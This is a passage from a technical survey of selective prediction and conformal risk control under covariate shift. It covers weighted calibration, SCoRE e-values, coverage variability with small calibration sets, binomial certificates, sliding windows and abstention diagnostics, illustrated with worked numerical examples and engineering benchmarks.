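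Almeida, Bravo and colleagues (2025), in *High Probability Risk Control Under Covariate Shift*, extend learn-then-test by weighting the calibration losses. They compare this with rejection sampling, which keeps each source case with a probability proportional to its weight, so that the remaining cases resemble the target. In the three-group example, rejection sampling would keep all the cases from C but only 5.7% of those from A, leaving about 200 of 1,000. Weighting missed fewer frauds than rejection sampling on a synthetic fraud-detection task with a capped false-positive rate, and it gave smaller prediction sets on an image task with capped miscoverage. According to *Certify or Refuse*, one of the 2025 paper's theorems also covers selective risk, although the paper's treatment of estimated weights assumes a given accuracy for them.

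The binomial test no longer works with unequal weights, but a designer can multiply the rewritten loss by w(x) and test whether its average is below zero. With a 10% cap and a system that answers only in A, the weighted average is 0.20 × (0.02 − 0.10) = −0.016. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average is likely to differ from the true average, gives a margin of 0.010 at δ = 0.1 with 1,000 cases, so the threshold passes. This margin depends on A's weight of 0.286, because abstentions contribute zero whatever their weight. Using the overall maximum weight of 5 would give a margin of 0.17, and the threshold would fail.

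*Certify or Refuse* found the same pattern in one family of simulations. The number of labelled cases required had a rank correlation of 0.936 with a measure based on the weights of answered inputs, and 0.026 with the effective sample size of the whole calibration set.

### SCoRE

Many errors are matters of degree. A radiology report can omit one minor finding or several serious ones, for example. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, present SCoRE, a method for any loss L between 0 and 1. It controls one of two quantities:

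- Marginal deployment risk (MDR) is the expected loss per input, where an abstention counts as zero.
- Selective deployment risk (SDR) is the expected value of a batch's total loss on answered inputs divided by its number of answers. A batch without answers again counts as zero.

If L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one, MDR is generalized risk and SDR is the false discovery rate from conformal selection.

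SCoRE computes a risk-adjusted e-value for each new input. This is a number E that is never negative and satisfies

average of E × L ≤ 1.

A large E is evidence that the unknown loss L is small. To keep MDR at or below q, the system answers only when E ≥ 1/q. Whenever it answers, qE is at least 1, so the loss L is at most qEL. Averaging gives MDR ≤ q.

To control SDR, the system finds the largest k for which at least k inputs in the batch have E ≥ m/(qk), and answers those inputs. Each answered input adds L/k, which is at most q × E × L/m, to the average loss over answered inputs. Summing over the m inputs gives SDR ≤ q. This holds for any dependence among the e-values, so the method avoids the difficulty that weighted p-values cause.

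#### The weighted e-value

Fix a cut-off t on the risk score, and suppose for the moment that the new input's loss is known. Then

E = (total weight of all n + 1 cases) / (weighted loss of the cases with scores up to t)

if the new input's score is at most t, and E = 0 otherwise. By the same shuffling argument as for weighted conformal sets, the average of E × L is exactly 1.

Since the loss on the new case is unknown, SCoRE computes E for every possible loss from 0 to 1 and keeps the smallest result. When the loss is either 0 (correct) or 1 (wrong), SCoRE only needs to compute E with the loss set to 1, because E × L is zero whenever the answer is correct.

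For SDR, t is the largest cut-off at which the estimated risk stays within the cap. This estimate is the weighted loss up to t divided by the total weight, then divided by the share of the batch with scores up to t. The new input always counts towards that share.

Suppose a batch of 100 target inputs has 20 from A, 30 from B and 50 from C, and the cap is 15%. The table uses the same 100 calibration cases, and each row includes the new input's own weight.

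| New input from | Total weight | Weighted errors | Estimated SDR | E-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100.3 | 5.1 | 10.1% | 19.8 |
| B | 101.5 | 6.3 | 12.4% | 16.1 |
| C | 105 | 29.8 | 28.4% | 0 |

For inputs from A or B, the cut-off admits both groups. An input from C would need a cut-off that admits all three groups, which puts the estimate above the cap, so the input's e-value is 0. With k = 50, the required e-value is 100/(0.15 × 50) = 13.3, and the system answers the inputs from A and B with a true selective risk of 9.8%. With a 10% cap, it would answer only the 20 inputs from A, because both estimates for A and B together are slightly too high. Without weights, it would answer all 100 inputs at either cap and get 24.9% of them wrong.

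For MDR there is a shortcut. The rule reduces to weighted conformal risk control, with each calibration case's weight multiplied by its loss.

The finite-sample guarantees require known weights. When the weights are estimated, Bai and Jin prove control only in the limit, as the estimates converge to the true weights. With a further adjustment that balances the estimated losses between calibration and test inputs, it is enough for either the weights or the loss model to converge.

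### Choosing the measure that fits the budget

MDR suits applications with a fixed limit on the total number of errors. A clinic that processes 1,000 images a day and can tolerate 50 errors can set q = 5%, which keeps the expected number of errors within 50 however many images the system answers. But if the system answers only 100, half of those answers could be wrong without exceeding the limit, so a doctor reading them would have little reason to trust them.

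SDR suits applications where someone spends money or acts on each answer. A laboratory that pays to test every selected compound needs most of them to be worth testing, whether it selects ten or a thousand. The same applies to automated reports that doctors will read and act on.

SDR approximates ordinary selective risk, the error rate among answered cases, only when batches are large. With a batch of one, SDR equals MDR, because an abstention counts as zero. An operator who must handle each input as it arrives can use a fixed threshold from learn-then-test, which caps selective risk without a batch.

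### What the SCoRE experiments tested

Bai and Jin ran three applications, each with 100 random splits of the data.

| Task | Loss | Calibration cases | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting drug candidates | Difficulty of synthesis if the compound is inactive | About 270 | By molecular weight |
| Predicting length of stay in intensive care | Squared error | 1,000 | None |
| Accepting automated chest X-ray reports | Weighted count of wrong findings | 100 | None |

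The drug figure is for the smallest dataset described, which has 906 compounds. Average losses stayed within their targets in all three applications, even with estimated weights in the drug task. The X-ray reports came from an old model that used GPT-2 to write the text, so that test is more useful for judging SCoRE's calibration with 100 labels than for judging current report writers.

The drug experiment is a weak test of the weighting. Its weights follow a function that stays between 0.5 and 1, so no compound can count more than twice as much as another. Bai and Jin also simulated three shifts with estimated weights, and SCoRE controlled both risks. In all three, the largest weight is less than five times the smallest, whereas in the three-group example a case from C counts 17.5 times as much as one from A.

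The simulations without shift used 1,000 calibration cases, batches of 100 and targets from 5% to 50%. SCoRE answered far more often than rules that add a safety margin valid for every threshold at once. For MDR, one such rule used Hoeffding's inequality over 101 thresholds. Its margin at 90% confidence would be 0.062, so it could never answer at a 5% target. The comparison favours SCoRE somewhat, because these rules are guaranteed to control the error for most individual calibration sets, while SCoRE is guaranteed to control it only on average.

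SCoRE's basic version kept the SDR below the allowed level, especially with small calibration sets. Dividing all the e-values in a batch by one random number between 0 and 1 raises the answer rate and preserves the SDR guarantee, but two runs on the same batch can then answer different inputs.

### What the guarantees cost

These methods keep their guarantees with any risk score fixed in advance, but the system may answer few inputs if the score is poor. If every input in the three-group example had the same score, every weighted p-value would be at least 25%. Under a 15% cap, the system would then abstain on every target input, whereas the score that separates the groups lets it answer half of them.

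When all answers are worth the same, the best score ranks inputs by expected loss, as Chow's rule does. When some are worth more than others, Bai and Jin show that the best order depends on the measure. The best score for MDR is expected loss divided by reward, while for SDR q is subtracted from the expected loss before dividing. Suppose one case has an expected loss of 0.15, and another has an expected loss of 0.10 but only a third of the reward. MDR control should favour the first, but SDR control with q = 0.10 should favour the second, because its expected loss does not exceed q. In the real applications, accounting for rewards made little difference.

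None of these methods guarantees a minimum answer rate, so a system can satisfy them by abstaining almost always. *Certify or Refuse* requires a minimum answer rate as well as a cap on selective risk. It uses labelled source cases to check the cap and unlabelled target inputs to check the answer rate, and it certifies no threshold unless it can establish both. In 1,024 simulated settings, it certified a threshold in 583 with known weights and in 8 with estimated weights, without a violation. Plugging estimates directly into the two requirements led to statistically significant violations in 662 settings.

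The procedure issued no certificate on a real shift, from SQuAD's questions about Wikipedia to questions about news articles. More data cannot always prevent this. *Certify or Refuse* proves that when only an upper bound on the weights is known, no procedure can match the known-weight results across all such shifts at any sample size. The paper's certificate for estimated weights therefore assumes that the designer has divided the inputs in advance into cells within which the weight is constant.

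## Small calibration windows

Designers often have only a few dozen labelled cases that resemble current conditions. Labels can be expensive, and when inputs drift, older cases no longer represent current ones. Calibrating each group separately leaves even fewer cases per calibration. In the three-group example, only about ten of 100 source cases come from group C. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, describe the same problem in aircraft design, where engineers want a separate error estimate for each region of the aircraft but their costly datasets contain few cases from some regions.

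### Minimum sizes for conformal sets

An unweighted conformal threshold is the kth smallest of n calibration scores, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. It is finite only if k is at most n, which requires

n ≥ (1 − α)/α.

Standard split conformal prediction needs at least 9 calibration cases at α = 0.1, 19 at α = 0.05 and 99 at α = 0.01. With fewer cases, every prediction set contains every label and the system always abstains.

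With weights, the total calibration weight takes the place of n, and the requirement grows in proportion to the new input's own weight:

| New input from | Weight | Total weight needed at α = 0.1 | At α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.286 | 2.6 | 5.4 |
| B | 1.5 | 13.5 | 28.5 |
| C | 5 | 45 | 95 |

A sample of 45 source cases has a total weight of 45 on average, but the total depends heavily on how many cases from C it contains. At α = 0.1, such a sample is enough for an input from C only about half the time.

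A finite threshold can still give poor coverage. With nine unweighted cases and α = 0.1, the threshold is the largest score. There is a 13% chance (0.8⁹) that all nine scores fall in the lowest 80% of the score distribution, in which case the sets cover less than 80% of future cases.

### How realised set coverage varies

The same reasoning gives the whole distribution of realised set coverage, meaning the coverage of one particular threshold on future data. Assume that the scores are independent and continuous. Replace each calibration score with the share of future true-label scores at or below it. These shares are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the realised coverage C is the kth smallest of them. C is at most t exactly when at least k of the n shares are at most t, so

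P(C ≤ t) = the sum, for j from k to n, of (n choose j) × tʲ × (1 − t)ⁿ⁻ʲ.

Differentiating makes neighbouring terms cancel and leaves a density proportional to tᵏ⁻¹(1 − t)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, which is the density of the Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. Its mean is k/(n + 1) and its variance is k(n + 1 − k)/((n + 1)²(n + 2)).

Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas (2026) point out in *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* that the usual conformal guarantee concerns only mean coverage. The table shows the spread of coverage at α = 0.1.

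| Calibration cases | k | Mean coverage | Standard deviation | Chance of coverage below 85% | Below 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 90.0% | 9.0 points | 23% | 13% |
| 20 | 19 | 90.5% | 6.3 points | 18% | 7% |
| 30 | 28 | 90.3% | 5.2 points | 15% | 4% |
| 100 | 91 | 90.1% | 3.0 points | 6% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 901 | 90.0% | 0.9 points | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

A better model gives smaller sets but does not change these figures. Ties between scores, as in the three-group example, can only raise coverage.

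Even with 100 cases, 45% of calibration sets give coverage below 90%. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues therefore propose a guarantee for the single predictor that the designer builds. With 100 cases, the Beta distribution gives only a 6% chance of coverage below 90% if the designer uses the 95th smallest score instead of the 91st. This change also raises average coverage to 94%, which makes the prediction sets larger. To keep the chance of coverage below 90% at or below 10%, a designer needs at least 22 cases, because 0.9²² is the first power of 0.9 below 0.1.

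### Effective sample size

Unequal weights make a calibration set behave like a smaller one. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size:

ESS = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

If every case has the same variance, a weighted average is as noisy as a plain average of ESS cases. In the three-group example, the weights of the 100 source cases sum to 100 and their squares sum to 301, so the ESS is 100²/301, or about 33. The ten cases from C contribute 250 of the 301.

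For large samples, the ESS is about n/(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between target and source, defined as the source average of (w − 1)². In the example, χ² is 2.0, so weighting reduces the ESS to about a third of n.

Putting the ESS into the Beta formula is an unproven rule of thumb. An ESS of 33 gives a standard deviation of 4.8 points, compared with 3.0 for 100 unweighted cases. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* derives a Beta distribution in one special case, where every weight is either zero or the same positive number, so the cases with positive weight act as an ordinary calibration set.

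In general, the spread also depends on where the errors fall, which the ESS ignores. The same paper shows that for large n the variance of realised coverage is

(α²(1 + χ²) + (1 − 2α) × M)/n,

where M is the target average of w(x), counting only the cases that the sets miss. If all the misses were in A, 100 cases at α = 0.1 would give a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If they were all in C, it would be 6.6 points. The ESS is 33 either way.

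### Proved bounds for one calibration set

In *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift*, Pournaderi and Xiang (2024) found that realised coverage on four public datasets, with an 80% target, had heavier tails under weighted calibration than under ordinary calibration without shift. They also proved a bound on those tails, but it contains an unspecified constant, so a designer cannot use it to certify a system.

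The 2026 paper removes that constant with a short argument. If a weighted threshold covers too little, it must lie below a fixed quantile of the target scores, which means that too much calibration weight lies below that quantile. This is unlikely for a sum of independent terms, and a single concentration inequality bounds its probability.

To use the result, the designer runs the weighted quantile at 1 − α + γ instead of 1 − α. Coverage is then at least 1 − α for all but a share δ of calibration sets if

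nγ² / (2α²(1 + χ²) + 2(1 − 2α + 2γ)Λ + ⅔(αB + γ)γ) ≥ ln(1/δ).

B is the largest weight, and Λ is the largest value M could take, which occurs when all the misses fall on the most heavily weighted inputs. In the example, B is 5 and Λ is 0.5 at α = 0.1. With δ = 0.1, γ drops below 0.1 at about 254 cases. With fewer cases, the required quantile is 100% or more, so the certified set contains every label. With 1,000 cases, γ is 0.047, so the designer would calibrate at 94.7% to certify 90%.

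Bounds that depend only on the largest weight can require far more data. With a largest weight of 4 and α = δ = 0.05, the paper's simplest bound becomes informative only at about 9,600 cases, and a version that accounts for variance becomes informative at about 1,100. The largest weight is an especially poor guide when it applies to few inputs. In the paper's example, a subgroup grows from 0.05% of the source to 1% of the target. Its weight is about 21, but χ² is only 0.2.

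No choice of threshold can avoid the chi-squared cost altogether. For any threshold rule and a large enough sample, there is a score distribution on which realised coverage misses 1 − α, in one direction or the other, by at least

√((1 + χ²)α(1 − α)/n) / (4√2)

with probability at least a quarter. For 100 cases in the example, that is 0.9 points.

### Declining to certify

A method can also refuse to pick a threshold when it has too little data. Lou and Luo (2026) do this in *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction*. Their method simulates many possible target distributions from one calibration set:

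1. Draw a random number from an exponential distribution for each calibration case and multiply it by the case's importance weight.
2. Do the same for one imaginary test case, giving it the average target weight and the worst possible loss.
3. Divide by the total, so that the results form a probability distribution, and compute the expected loss at each threshold.
4. Repeat, then choose the smallest threshold that keeps the loss within its limit in 95% of the draws.

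If no threshold passes, the method certifies none. Lou and Luo prove that the simulated distribution is the exact Bayesian posterior for given weights, and that the simulated probabilities follow a Dirichlet distribution, the multivariate form of the Beta, only when all the weights are equal. A Dirichlet distribution based on the ESS is therefore an approximation.

The test used synthetic data in which each input had four yes-or-no outcomes and the target data contained more of the hard inputs. The limit on the average loss was 0.4, and each method was meant to exceed it in at most 5% of trials. The table gives the actual share of certified trials that exceeded the limit, out of 10,000 trials with estimated weights.

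| Method | 10 calibration cases | 250 calibration cases |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted Bayesian | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| Unweighted Bayesian | 28.2% | 100% |
| Unweighted, with a concentration bound | 5.7% | 100% |
| Weighted conformal risk control | 13.2% | 43.7% |

With ten cases and an ESS of about 7, the weighted Bayesian method certified no threshold in 93% of trials. The unweighted version certified one every time and exceeded the risk limit in 28% of trials. The unweighted concentration bound looked almost acceptable with ten cases, because its wide safety margin offset the error from ignoring the shift. With more data the margin shrank but the error remained, and with 250 cases the bound failed in every trial. Weighted conformal risk control guarantees only that the average risk stays within the limit, so frequent violations on individual calibration sets do not contradict its guarantee.

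A 95% posterior probability is not the same as a 95% success rate, as the 7.9% failure rate shows. The gap can be much larger if the weights are wrong. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, Lou and Luo estimated the weights from the classifier's output probabilities alone, and the failure rate rose to 28.0%. The estimated weights were too even, so the problem could not be detected from the ESS, which stayed near 80% of the sample. When they added summary measures of uncertainty, such as the entropy of those probabilities, the failure rate fell to 6.5%.

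### Binomial certificates for reject-option thresholds

Learn-then-test uses the binomial distribution of errors among answered cases to test whether selective risk is below a single cap. The same calculation gives an upper limit on selective risk if the designer fixes the threshold in advance and there is no shift. This Clopper-Pearson limit is the largest risk at which the observed number of errors or fewer would still have probability at least δ.

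With no errors among n answered cases, the upper confidence limit on selective risk is the value that satisfies (1 − risk)ⁿ = δ, where 1 − δ is the confidence level. Certifying a selective risk below 5% with 95% confidence therefore takes 59 answered cases, since 0.95⁵⁹ is 0.048. With one error it takes 93 answered cases, and with two errors it takes 124. If the system answers only 20% of inputs, getting 59 answered cases takes about 295 labelled inputs.

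A good system can easily fail such a small test. In group A, where the true error rate is 2%, it has only a 30% chance of answering 59 cases in a row correctly. With 208 answered cases, the certificate allows up to five errors, and a system that answers only in A passes about three quarters of the time. The certificate also holds on the target, because every answered case has the same weight.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, used binomial bounds of this kind in an early method for choosing a threshold with a guaranteed selective risk. Their algorithm runs a binary search over the confidence values and bounds the risk at each step. To keep the overall guarantee, it divides δ among the steps. With 1,000 labelled cases there are ten steps, so each gets a δ of 0.005, and certifying a 5% risk takes 104 answered cases with no errors instead of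 59. Learn-then-test doesn't need to divide δ when the designer fixes the order of the thresholds in advance.

*SIFT* warns that replacing the exact binomial limit with a normal approximation gives only a large-sample guarantee. The problem is clearest when there are no errors, because the standard normal formula then gives an upper limit of 0% on the error rate, even after a single correct answer.

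A fair audit of a threshold chosen because it did well on the calibration set needs new cases. *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction* (2026) proves that, at the usual confidence levels, the Clopper–Pearson lower limit is never above the observed error rate. An auditor who rejects a threshold only when the lower limit exceeds the error cap will therefore never reject one that met the cap on the same data, however many thresholds the designer tried.

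A designer may also want to certify a minimum answer rate. Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, bound the selective risk, the answer rate and the system's usefulness together, for a threshold chosen from a finite list. A simple bound on selective risk widens in proportion to 1 divided by the minimum answer rate. Their bound also uses the variance of the losses and widens only with the square root of that ratio, so at a minimum answer rate of 10%, the factor is about 3.2 instead of 10.

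### Comparing certificates on small samples

*Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* compares nine kinds of certificate. Its smallest benchmark, NyayaBench v2, has 134 calibration cases, which are requests to personal AI agents sorted into 20 intents. The classifier, a small text model, gets about 44% of the requests wrong. The next table shows the answer rate under a 10% error cap with 90% confidence.

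| Certificate | Answer rate |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding, corrected for 100 thresholds | none certified |
| Hoeffding with learn-then-test | 3.4% |
| PAC-Bayes, using data from another benchmark | 14.4% |
| Clopper–Pearson with learn-then-test | 18.5% |
| Betting with learn-then-test | 18.5% |
| Betting, using data from another benchmark | 18.5% |

Hoeffding's inequality assumes the worst possible variance. With 134 cases, it adds a margin of 9.3 percentage points to the observed risk, so even one error puts the bound above the target risk. Clopper–Pearson uses the exact distribution of the number of errors and allows up to eight.

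A betting certificate tests a candidate value of the risk by betting against it on each case in turn, starting with an imaginary stake of 1. If the candidate is correct, the stake is unlikely ever to reach 1/δ, so reaching 1/δ rules the candidate out. Using data from another benchmark to choose the first bets made no difference at the 10% cap and raised the answer rate only from 5.5% to 6.9% at a 5% cap.

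The cap in this comparison applies to generalized risk, the share of all requests that get a wrong answer. At an answer rate of 18.5%, it would allow more than half of the answers to be wrong. In the test, 2.1% of all requests got a wrong answer, or about 11% of those answered.

The paper's results are mixed, although it concludes that betting gives the tightest certificates without outside data. On MASSIVE, with 549 calibration cases and a 1% cap, the model answered 48.5% of queries using Clopper–Pearson but only 6.0% using betting. Under a 2% cap, betting was slightly ahead, at 62.7% against 59.1%.

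The recommended minimum of about 120 verified cases for a 10% cap is also specific to Hoeffding's inequality with learn-then-test. Correcting for 100 thresholds raises it to about 350. With Clopper–Pearson, 22 error-free cases are enough at the same confidence level. More cases still help, since a calibration set of 22 would often contain an error at any useful answer rate.

### Venn-Abers pairs from small blocks

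Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions*, prove that any procedure that is perfectly calibrated on its own sample must divide the inputs into bins and give each bin its average label. In isotonic regression these bins are the blocks, so a Venn-Abers pair has a width of 1/(n + 1) in a fixed block of n calibration cases. Nine cases give a width of 0.1 and 19 give 0.05. Conformal thresholds also become finite at these sizes for α = 0.1 and 0.05, because in both calculations the new input counts as one of n + 1 cases.

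A small block can force the system to abstain. The system answers with class 1 only if p0 is above 1 − c, and p0 is at most n/(n + 1), which it reaches when all n calibration cases in the block are positive. At c = 0.2, the block therefore needs at least five cases. A window of 20 source cases contains about four from B. If B formed its own block, the system would usually abstain there, although Chow's rule would answer.

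Small blocks also make misleading pairs more likely. Five cases from C have an 8% chance of all being positive. If they then form a separate block, p0 is 0.83 and the system answers in that block instead of abstaining.

Calibration improves slowly as the window gets longer. Van der Laan and Alaa cite a result that the mean squared calibration error of isotonic regression shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/3), where n is the number of calibration cases. At that rate, halving the root-mean-square error takes eight times as many cases.

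### Choosing the length of a sliding window

When a system recalibrates on its most recent n labelled cases, a short window makes the threshold noisy, while a long one includes cases from conditions that no longer hold.

Suppose the set coverage of a fixed threshold falls by 2 percentage points per 100 cases. This is roughly what would happen to the unweighted system if its inputs moved gradually from the source mix to the target mix over 800 cases. The average case in a window of n is n/2 cases old. If coverage falls by b per case, the window therefore loses about bn/2 of coverage to drift, and the mean squared error is approximately

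(bn/2)² + α(1 − α)/n.

| Window | Coverage lost to drift | Standard deviation from sampling | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cases | 0.25 points | 6.0 points | 6.0 points |
| 100 cases | 1 point | 3.0 points | 3.2 points |
| 200 cases | 2 points | 2.1 points | 2.9 points |
| 400 cases | 4 points | 1.5 points | 4.3 points |
| 800 cases | 8 points | 1.1 points | 8.1 points |

The combined error is smallest with a window of about 165 cases. If the drift were eight times as fast, the best window would be about a quarter as long, or 41 cases, and its combined error would be 5.7 points. If labels arrive 200 cases late, drift adds another 4 points of error to every window.

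Giving older cases gradually less weight does not avoid the tradeoff. If each case counts 1% less than the one after it, the ESS is 199 and the average age is 99 cases, almost the same as in an unweighted window of 200 cases.

Importance weights can do better than a small window if the drift is pure covariate shift. In the three-group example, 500 old source cases with correct weights have an effective sample size (ESS) of 166, about the size of the best window, and drift does not reduce coverage. These weights cannot correct conditional shift, so the system then needs recent labels, even though a small window of them adds noise.

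Neighbouring cases in a window are often related, for example because they come from the same patient or user. Ramos and colleagues show that dependence among calibration cases changes the distribution of realised coverage. If each patient contributes five nearly identical cases, a window of 100 cases gives about as much information as 20 independent ones, and the standard deviation of realised coverage is about 6 percentage points instead of 3. Lou and Luo warn that the effective sample size (ESS) doesn't account for this dependence, because it is computed from the weights alone.

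Consecutive windows also share most of their cases, so an unlucky threshold can persist until the cases responsible for it leave the window. Even when windows don't overlap, a designer who issues a separate 95% certificate for each of 50 windows should allow for two or three wrong certificates.

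## When overlap and shift diagnostics should trigger abstention

An operator who suspects that the inputs have changed can decline one input, decline a whole region of inputs, or stop the system until someone recalibrates it. Suppose the three-group system is running on the target at c = 0.2, and an alarm suggests that the probability of class 1 in B may have fallen from 0.85 to 0.60. The expected costs are:

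| Response to the alarm | If B is unchanged | If B has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Keep answering in A and B | 0.149 | 0.224 |
| Decline B as well as C | 0.164 | 0.164 |
| Stop the system | 0.200 | 0.200 |

Stopping all predictions has a lower expected loss than continuing only if the probability that region B has changed is above 68%. Abstaining only in B is better than continuing once that probability reaches 20%, and it leads to a smaller loss than stopping whether or not B has changed. A full stop therefore makes sense mainly when the operator cannot tell which region has changed.

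### Declining one input

Weighted conformal prediction already makes the system abstain on any input whose test-point share exceeds α. But the share can be small even when the input is unlike any calibration case, as with group D in the section on conformal sets, which made up 1% of both source and target.

Distance from the source data can identify some of these inputs. The operator measures the distance from the new input to its kth nearest training input, and does the same for n held-out source inputs. The p-value is 1 plus the number of held-out inputs whose distance is at least as large, divided by n + 1. If the system declines inputs with a p-value of 1% or less, exchangeability ensures that it declines at most 1% of source inputs. It needs at least 99 held-out inputs to decline any. A low p-value does not show that an input is hard to classify.

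Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, also measure the distance to the nearest inputs from deployment. They estimate the importance weight as

(distance to source neighbours / distance to deployment neighbours)ᵖ,

where p is the number of features. An input that is far from the source but close to other deployment inputs probably belongs to a new cluster, so the operator should consider declining the whole region. An input far from both is more likely an isolated oddity. The weight itself is fragile, because with 64 features a distance ratio of 1.1 already gives a weight of 446. Wang and colleagues clip the weights to keep them stable.

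Many systems instead abstain when the prediction interval is wide, in the hope that unfamiliar inputs get wide intervals. Srivastava and Kassetty (2026), in *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty*, tested this on molecules whose core structures did not appear in the training data. For a model of lipophilicity (how readily a molecule dissolves in fat), interval width had a rank correlation of 0.31 with the variance of labels among similar training molecules and 0.18 with novelty. After they controlled for label variance, the correlation with novelty fell to 0.07.

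The model's errors had a correlation of 0.22 with novelty and 0.16 with label variance. On a second task, predicting whether molecules cross the blood–brain barrier, errors correlated with label variance (0.26) but barely with novelty (0.04). A designer therefore needs labelled cases from new regions to find out which of the two signals is useful.

### Declining a region

The classifier that estimates the importance weights can also show where source and target overlap, through its estimated probability η(x) that input x came from the target. With equal numbers of source and target inputs in the pool, η is 0.22 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.83 for C. As a rule of thumb, a designer might abstain in every region where η is above 0.9, which corresponds to a weight above 9.

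This kind of trimming also protects the inputs that remain. Suppose again that C makes up 0.1% of the source, so each case from C has a weight of 500. A calibration set of 500 cases has a 39% chance of containing at least one case from C. If it contains exactly one, that case carries about two thirds of the total weight, and its score can determine the threshold for A and B. Removing C from both the calibration set and the answered inputs avoids this.

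The coverage theorem still applies after trimming if the designer fixes the region without using the calibration data. The guarantee then applies only to the smaller, trimmed population, which is 40% A and 60% B in this example. Selective kernel mean matching, described in the section on estimating weights, involves a similar trade-off.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Topological Treatment Effects* (2026) describes a gradual version of trimming for medical comparisons in which some people were very unlikely to receive one of the treatments. It changes the target to an "overlap population", which gives most weight to people who could plausibly have received either treatment. For the three groups, this replaces the weights 0.286, 1.5 and 5 with the values of η, which cannot exceed 1. The new population is 43% A, 33% B and 23% C. Infinite thresholds become rarer, but the guarantee no longer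 applies to the site where C makes up half of the inputs.

Neither method checks whether a region has enough calibration cases. Group D has a weight of 1, so trimming would keep it even if the calibration set contained none of its members. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) estimates how much of a system's operation falls in states with too little data to support a chosen level of reliability. If that share is large, average set coverage can look fine while errors concentrate in those states. The designer can collect more cases from them or merge them into broader states.

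### What a low effective sample size means

The effective sample size (ESS), which falls as the weights become more uneven, describes the whole calibration set. A low value is therefore a reason to hold back the whole system. It also predicts how often the test-point share will trigger abstention. If the weights are correct, the average weight of a target input is roughly the total calibration weight divided by the ESS. An input with that weight has a test-point share of

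1/(ESS + 1).

A test input of average weight holds more than α of the total weight when the effective sample size (ESS) is below (1 − α)/α, which is 9 at α = 0.1 and 19 at α = 0.05. In the three-group example, 100 calibration cases have an ESS of 33, so such an input holds 2.9% of the total weight.

Wrong weights can still have a high ESS. *Transporting Randomized Trial Effects to Real-World Populations via Riesz-Calibrated Optimal Transport* (2026) compared two sets of weights as overlap got worse. The ESS of the better set fell from 828 to 134, while the ESS of weights from a misspecified logistic model fell only from 899 to 644, because the model failed to detect the shift. The bias of the logistic weights was four to seven times larger, and the coverage of their intervals fell towards 58%.

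Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, found a more extreme case in classifiers that screen prompts for harmful content. For three of the four classifiers, a logistic model separated source from target data perfectly, and clipping then set every calibration weight to the same minimum. Equal weights give the highest possible effective sample size (ESS), even though they no longer correct for the shift. On the one type of shift that Leong remeasured, reducing the features to 32 dimensions raised set coverage by 20.5 and 33 percentage points for two of the classifiers.

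### The engineering benchmark

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* tested 12 methods on seven datasets, with a target set coverage of 95%. It used three degrees of shift:

- No shift: a random split of the source into training and test cases.
- Soft shift: the target concentrates at one end of a physical variable, such as temperature, but still overlaps the source.
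- Hard shift: on five datasets, the target lies entirely beyond the source's range. On the other two, the relation between inputs and outcome changes.

Eleven of the twelve methods always return a finite interval. They include Gaussian processes, neural networks, ensembles, tree-based models and three conformal methods. The twelfth, weighted conformalised quantile regression, adjusts a predicted interval with the weighted threshold and abstains when that threshold is infinite.

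Without shift, the four conformal methods reached at least 94.6% coverage on every dataset. Under soft shift, the 11 methods that always answer averaged 81% to 94% coverage, and most were 5 to 10 points lower in their worst subgroup. Under hard shift, their averages fell to 40% to 75%. The weighted method abstained on 85% of hard-shift inputs, averaged over the datasets. The next table gives its results, with set coverage measured only on the inputs it answered.

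| Dataset and hard shift | Soft: ESS | Soft: abstains | Soft: coverage | Hard: ESS | Hard: abstains | Hard: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength, older specimens | 38 | 26% | 95% | 60 | 97% | 67% |
| Building heating load, more glazing | 12 | 54% | 94% | 47 | 100% | – |
| Power-plant output, hotter weather | 172 | 0% | 97% | 46 | 95% | 93% |
| Yacht resistance, higher speeds | 7 | 76% | 90% | 10 | 100% | – |
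| Naval turbine wear, higher speeds | 130 | 0% | 94% | 86 | 100% | – |
| Aircraft engine life, new fault | 203 | 1% | 96% | 367 | 37% | 97% |
| Air-quality sensor, winter | 125 | 0% | 97% | 33 | 68% | 95% |

The soft-shift results fit the formula above. At α = 0.05, an input of average weight triggers abstention when the ESS is below 19. The method abstained on more than half of the inputs in the two datasets below that level and on at most 1% in the four datasets with an ESS above 120.

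These abstentions were caused by too few effective calibration cases, and better weights would not have reduced them. On six datasets the researchers knew the exact soft-shift weights because they had created the shift themselves. The method abstained on 28% of inputs with exact weights and 26% with estimated weights, and coverage on the answered inputs did not differ significantly.

Under hard shift, effective sample size (ESS) is a poor guide to how often a method will abstain. An operator who saw only the turbine data's ESS of 86 would have expected few abstentions, but the method abstained on every input. ESS missed this because it uses only the weights of calibration cases, which all lie within the range of the source data. Inputs beyond that range get much larger weights.

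Abstaining on most inputs did not make the remaining answers reliable. On the concrete-strength data, the method gave prediction intervals for about eight inputs per run, and only 67% of them contained the true strength. Overall set coverage is 99% if abstentions count as covered, which hides this failure.

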